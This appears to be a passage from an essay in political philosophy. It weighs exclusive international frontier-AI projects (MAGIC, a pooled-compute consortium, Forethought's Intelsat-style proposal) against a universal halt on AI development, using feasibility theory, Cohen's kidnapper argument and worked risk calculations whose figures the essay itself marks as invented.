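Every country could join MAGIC, and all members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the early results to be scientific discoveries, perhaps including cures for diseases, which cost almost nothing to share. Dividing the profits from general-purpose AI would be harder, and they don't explain how to do it. They would also limit who could join the most advanced research, and vet its results before sharing them even with scientists from member countries. A member such as Brazil could therefore receive a new cancer drug without learning much about the system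 that designed it.

MAGIC has no voting rule, and Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept the ban. *Taking control* (2023), a later account of the idea, describes it as giving the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. That would depend on the voting rule. Two years later, Barnett and Scher still listed as an open research question which controls would make such a project properly democratic. If MIRI's two-member Council ran the laboratory, the regime would be exclusive, with the two members sharing the facility. If the other members could together block the next training run, those two would not have exclusive control.

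*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a joint project in which countries pool money to build computing infrastructure. One precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor funded by seven parties, including the United States, China and Russia. If security were good enough, the project could send its trained model to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country, which could adapt it to local needs. A Brazilian hospital, for example, would then rely on a Brazilian supplier instead of a foreign server that somebody could switch off. But every extra copy would give thieves another target, and a country that couldn't afford to take part might get no copy at all.

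*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought, has the most detailed voting rules and is modelled on the satellite network Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. The eight other founders (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

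Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and, as Forethought puts it, "call the shots day to day". Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just enough to pass anything without anyone else's votes, but the United States could block any decision.

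Half of the free shares would be split equally among countries and the other half by population, so Brazil would get about 0.16% of the project. To get a board seat, a country would have to contribute more than 1% of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and if the project raised that much, Brazil would have to pay more than $10 billion for a seat. Without a seat, it would still get a small share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

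This offers better compensation than NPT+, but the regime is still exclusive. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. Like Belfield, Forethought doesn't compare its project with a halt. It would even have the project train models three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, hoping that a bigger lead would leave room to slow down later.

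The founders would have some protection against an American takeover. Each could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. Brazil would have neither power. The treaty would be provisional, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI came first, Brazil would be negotiating those arrangements with countries that already had it.

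## Whether a halt that might fail counts against an exclusive regime

Critics of a universal halt can admit that it would be safer than an exclusive regime if it held, and fairer to Brazil. They say this doesn't matter, because nobody can have it. Their argument is short:

1. Only a feasible alternative can count against an arrangement.
2. A universal halt is not feasible.
3. So a universal halt cannot count against an exclusive regime.

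The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise that only feasible alternatives count sounds like common sense, since a hospital isn't bad just because it fails to cure patients nobody could cure. Buchanan and Keohane include the same condition in their test of comparative benefit. Doubts about detection and political will support the other premise, that a halt is infeasible. But "feasible" can mean two things, and the argument works only if it means the same thing in both premises.

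### Two meanings of "feasible"

The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, proposed a separate test for each meaning, and Hamlin (2017) quotes both in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The yes-or-no test counts an outcome as infeasible if bringing it about would break a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. The test of degree counts an outcome as more feasible the more likely people are to bring it about if they try. Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, names the economy, political institutions and culture as the most obvious ones.

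If "feasible" just means possible, a halt is feasible and the critics' argument fails. No law of physics stops governments from switching off chips. Lawford-Smith also counts some temporary limits as hard constraints, such as the size of a budget, and a critic could add the lack of finished tamper-resistant hardware. That may rule out some designs for now, but not a cruder halt in which inspectors check that chips stay off.

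If "feasible" means likely to succeed, a halt may well be infeasible, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring it. Lawford-Smith argues that an unlikely outcome can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, and that only an impossible outcome is never worth pursuing.

Critics can repair the argument by saying that a halt is so likely to fail that trying for one would be more dangerous than settling for an exclusive regime. This is a much better argument, but whether it works depends on how large the two risks are.

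### How reliable a halt would need to be

Choosing a plan only by its chance of success would be a mistake. In her doctoral thesis, *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, Lawford-Smith (2010) compares a plan that has an 80% chance of success with one that has a 70% chance. The 80% plan could still be the worse choice if its failure would be a catastrophe and the other plan's failure would not. She uses the standard method from decision theory, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

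Suppose that the total risk of catastrophe is 10% under an exclusive regime, 2% under a halt that holds and 25% under one that collapses. (All the risks in this example are invented.) If q is the chance that the halt holds, the percentage risk from trying it is

2q + 25(1 − q) = 25 − 23q.

The halt is less risky than the exclusive regime, which carries a 10% risk, only if the halt's probability of holding, q, is more than 15/23, or about 65%. A halt with even odds of holding would carry a 13.5% risk, so the exclusive regime would be safer.

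The answer changes if building resumes after the halt and adds 5 percentage points of risk, or if a collapse is no worse than an ordinary race, which carries a 20% risk.

| Risk if the halt collapses | Chance of holding it needs | Chance it needs if later building adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 83% |
| 20%, the same as a race | 56% | 77% |

The 25% figure applies if a failed halt is worse than no halt, because chips and ideas accumulate while followers catch up with the leaders. The 20% figure applies if a collapse returns the world to the race it would have had anyway. A failed halt could even leave the world better off if researchers used the time well. If the risk after a collapse were 15%, the halt would need only a 38% chance of holding, not counting later building.

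The extra 5 points make the comparison fair. The 10% for an exclusive regime covers the danger from everything its members go on to build, but the 2% for a halt covers only the time when nobody is building. Anyone who expects the halt to end one day should therefore add the risk from what is built afterward. This adjustment applies only to a halt that holds, because the figure for a collapse already includes the risk from the building that would follow.

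People who want a halt to last indefinitely can leave out the 5 points, but their halt then has to hold for much longer. If the chance of collapse is the same every year, a halt with a 65% chance of lasting ten years can have about a 4% chance of collapsing each year, but one with the same chance of lasting 50 years must have less than a 1% chance. Lawford-Smith treats durability as part of feasibility, since asking whether an outcome is feasible usually means asking whether it can last for a given time.

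The exclusive regime, NPT+, might collapse too, so it would be unfair to allow for failure only in the halt. If NPT+ carries a 10% risk while it works, and has a one-in-five chance of collapsing into a race with a 20% risk, its total risk is 12%. The halt then needs a 57% chance of holding instead of 65%.

The answer depends most on how risky it is to let a few states build. If that risk were only 5%, even a halt that was certain to hold would be more dangerous, because its total risk, including the risk from building after it ended, would be 7%. Someone with views closer to MIRI's might put the risk at 80% under an exclusive regime, 95% after a halt that collapses, and 7% under one that holds. For this person, a 17% chance of holding would be enough to justify trying a halt. A critic and a supporter could therefore agree on how likely a halt is to hold and still disagree about whether to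 try it.

The result also depends on the baseline. With the original figures, a halt needs only a 22% chance of holding to be safer than a 20% race. At 40%, it would be better than doing nothing but worse than an exclusive regime.

All of this assumes that governments have already signed a halt. If the leading states could still set up an exclusive regime after failed talks, the attempt would lose only some time, so a halt that would be reliable once signed is worth proposing even if agreement is unlikely.

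The comparison would change if trying for a halt used up the time or goodwill that an exclusive regime needed, and failure left the world with a race. In that case, if a halt had a 90% chance of holding, and so a risk of 4.3%, the talks would need about a 64% chance of success to be a better choice than the exclusive regime. Hamlin points out that two actions can each be feasible without both being feasible together. Critics would make a stronger case by arguing that pursuing a halt would prevent an exclusive regime than by arguing that a halt is impossible. But both arrangements begin with tracking chips and controlling their export, so governments could probably start there before choosing one.

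These calculations count only the risk of catastrophe. Someone who would accept one more percentage point of that risk in return for equal rules would settle for a halt with a 61% chance of holding. A person who minded losing years of medical progress would want the chance to be above 65%.

### An obstacle that the leading states create

Whether a halt holds depends largely on what the United States and China choose to do. People who say a halt can't be enforced may mean that inspectors couldn't catch violations, or that the strongest states won't let inspectors in. In the second case, the states that make a halt infeasible are the same ones that would gain from an exclusive regime.

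Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) examines arguments of this kind. One example is the argument that children should be with their parents, a kidnapper won't return a child unless the parents pay, and so the parents should pay. This may be good advice when a friend of the family gives it, but it is disgraceful coming from the kidnapper, even though the facts are the same, because he is the one keeping the child from its parents.

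Cohen was mainly interested in income inequality. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said talented people would work harder and the poor would end up better off. Cohen didn't dispute this. He imagined a rich person making the argument to a poor one, who could ask why the rich person would work less if the tax went back up. In his terms, a policy has a comprehensive justification only if the behaviour it assumes is justified too.

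The feasibility argument for an exclusive regime takes the behaviour of the leading states for granted. The argument is that the two leaders won't stop building and the world is safer with two builders than with ten, so every other state should agree not to build. A professor can argue this without embarrassment, but an American or Chinese diplomat who argues it to Brazilian officials should expect them to ask why the two leaders won't stop.

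The diplomat may have a good answer. Cohen doesn't claim that the talented rich are as bad as kidnappers, and in another of his examples, each side helps create the danger it warns about. In 1991, generals in Moscow could tell Lithuania's leaders to give up their drive for independence because the army would otherwise intervene and there would be bloodshed. The Lithuanians could reply that they would persist whatever the army did, so the generals should avoid bloodshed by staying out. The two sides weren't necessarily equally justified, even though both contributed to the danger.

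One possible answer is that nobody knows how to verify a halt, which is partly true because a small group doing secret research would be very hard to find. But a government that refuses to test inspections or fund research on them helps keep verification difficult. Hamlin points out that when nobody can eradicate a disease because there is no vaccine, the wish to eradicate it can help set research priorities. The same reasoning would favour funding research on verification.

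A better answer is that the other leading state won't stop. Lawford-Smith thinks that other people's motives limit what a person can achieve, but that the person's own unwillingness is no excuse. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, for example, while Australia can do little to take in people whose government keeps them at home. Similarly, neither the United States nor China can make the other stop. But if each would stop provided the other did, neither is limited by the other's unwillingness. A government can fully rely on this excuse only after its rival rejects a serious offer to stop on equal terms, and that hasn't happened to either government.

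This is also why it isn't enough to say that a halt would be easy if everyone cooperated. Lawford-Smith accepts that humanity could probably end global poverty if it tried, but says this may be of no interest when people almost certainly won't act together. The United States and China can't refuse to decide jointly until they have a way to do so, though each can help create one.

A president might say instead that the legislature would never ratify the treaty. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised a similar objection to Cohen, that people can't always summon a motive at will, and Cohen accepted that he hadn't ruled this out. A president who lacks the votes really can't deliver a halt, but this excuses the president more than the country.

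The diplomat could also say that building frontier AI is good for everyone, or that stopping would help dictators. Amodei says both. Cohen's criticism doesn't apply to this answer, because he was attacking only the claim that rewards make talented people work harder, when it is made without claiming they deserve or are entitled to the money. But a diplomat who gives this answer no longer needs the feasibility argument. They would have to show that building is better than a halt that works, which is much harder than showing that a halt might fail.

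### Choosing from what is on offer

Brazil still has to decide what to do, whoever is to blame. Cohen himself thinks paying kidnappers is often justified because so much is at stake.

Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, explains how both judgments can be right. People use feasibility for several purposes. To decide whom to blame, they ask what someone could have done by trying, but to make plans they need to know what that person will actually do. Carey imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. The campaigners may blame the voters for this, but would be irresponsible to ignore it when planning their campaign.

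Brazil can blame the United States and China for refusing to halt and still plan on the assumption that they will refuse. If its only options are an exclusive regime with a 10% risk and a race with a 20% risk, rejecting the regime because a halt would be better doubles the risk to Brazilians.

This reply is strong when it comes from someone who can't change the leading states' minds, but weaker when it comes from people inside those states. An American senator who supports an exclusive regime because the United States would never accept a halt is partly predicting how they themselves would vote.

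Paying a ransom may encourage more kidnapping. Similarly, if outsiders reward the leading states with a treaty that protects their position, those states have less reason to consider a halt. Carey warns that people who are too pessimistic about what is feasible may settle for less than they could have had and put better options out of reach. Under an exclusive regime, companies, armies and investors in the member states would also make plans that depend on building, which could make a halt harder to achieve every year.

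But an exclusive regime could also make a later halt easier. Governments that had tracked chips for ten years would know where most of them were, and members used to inspecting outsiders might be less shocked by inspecting each other. Whether the regime helps or hinders a halt depends largely on its terms, so Brazil should bargain over those before it signs.

### What the privileged states would owe

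Parents who pay a ransom don't concede that the kidnapper deserved it. *justice for we but not for me* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, says that giving in to threats may be a sensible general policy but this doesn't make it just.

Cohen thought the same about inequalities that exist because talented people demand extra pay. The political philosopher John Rawls had argued that such inequalities are just if they help the worst-off. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), another post on the blog, the writer recalls telling Cohen that Rawls's principle was "merely a compromise with injustice that we sometimes have to make", and that Cohen agreed.

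An exclusive regime might be a compromise of this sort, the best arrangement available for now but still unjust. Buchanan and Keohane say that people who judge an institution legitimate but flawed should try to reform it instead of rejecting it. Outsiders could therefore support the regime and still make demands of its members.

Excluded states could demand compensation, since they would give up the right to build while sharing the danger from the members that kept it. Members would have to pay in advance, because nobody could pay or receive compensation after human extinction. Money would be better than access to members' AI systems, because members could later cut off that access.

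Outsiders could also demand a say in decisions. Buchanan and Keohane think global democracy is out of reach for now, so this needn't mean one vote per country. They want institutions to give public reasons for their most important decisions and allow critics to respond in time. Before a large training run, for example, members of an AI club could publish their safety tests and answer objections from other countries.

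Publishing reasons may not be enough. Buchanan and Keohane say that accountability requires standards, information and some way to penalize those who fall short, and that it must be to the right people. They say the World Bank has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors. An AI club whose members answered only to each other would have the same fault. Outsiders could reserve the right to suspend their own promises if members broke theirs, but this threat wouldn't deter members if it came from a country like Brazil that couldn't build frontier AI anyway. A right to delay a dangerous training run would be much more useful to Brazil. The leading states would probably resist granting that right for some of the same reasons that they resist a halt.

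The members would also have a duty to seek a halt, at least if they justified their privilege by saying that a halt wasn't feasible. A government that could make a halt more feasible but did nothing would be prolonging the situation it used as an excuse. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that if an institution could become much more effective but never tries, the people in charge are either incompetent or not serious about the benefits they promised.

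Each member could start by publicly offering to stop if the others did. It could open some of its data centres to trial inspections and help pay for better ways to verify a halt. The treaty could also expire on a fixed date unless members showed that a halt was still not achievable. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament without such a deadline, and they still have nuclear weapons.

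One objection is that this asks too much of the leading states just because they are powerful. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or giving a duty to whoever has the resources to carry it out. But the danger comes largely from what the United States and China allow their companies to build, so their duty doesn't rest only on their power. Neither would have to stop alone. A government that made a serious offer, helped to develop inspections and was still refused would have done most of its duty, though it would have to ask again when circumstances changed.
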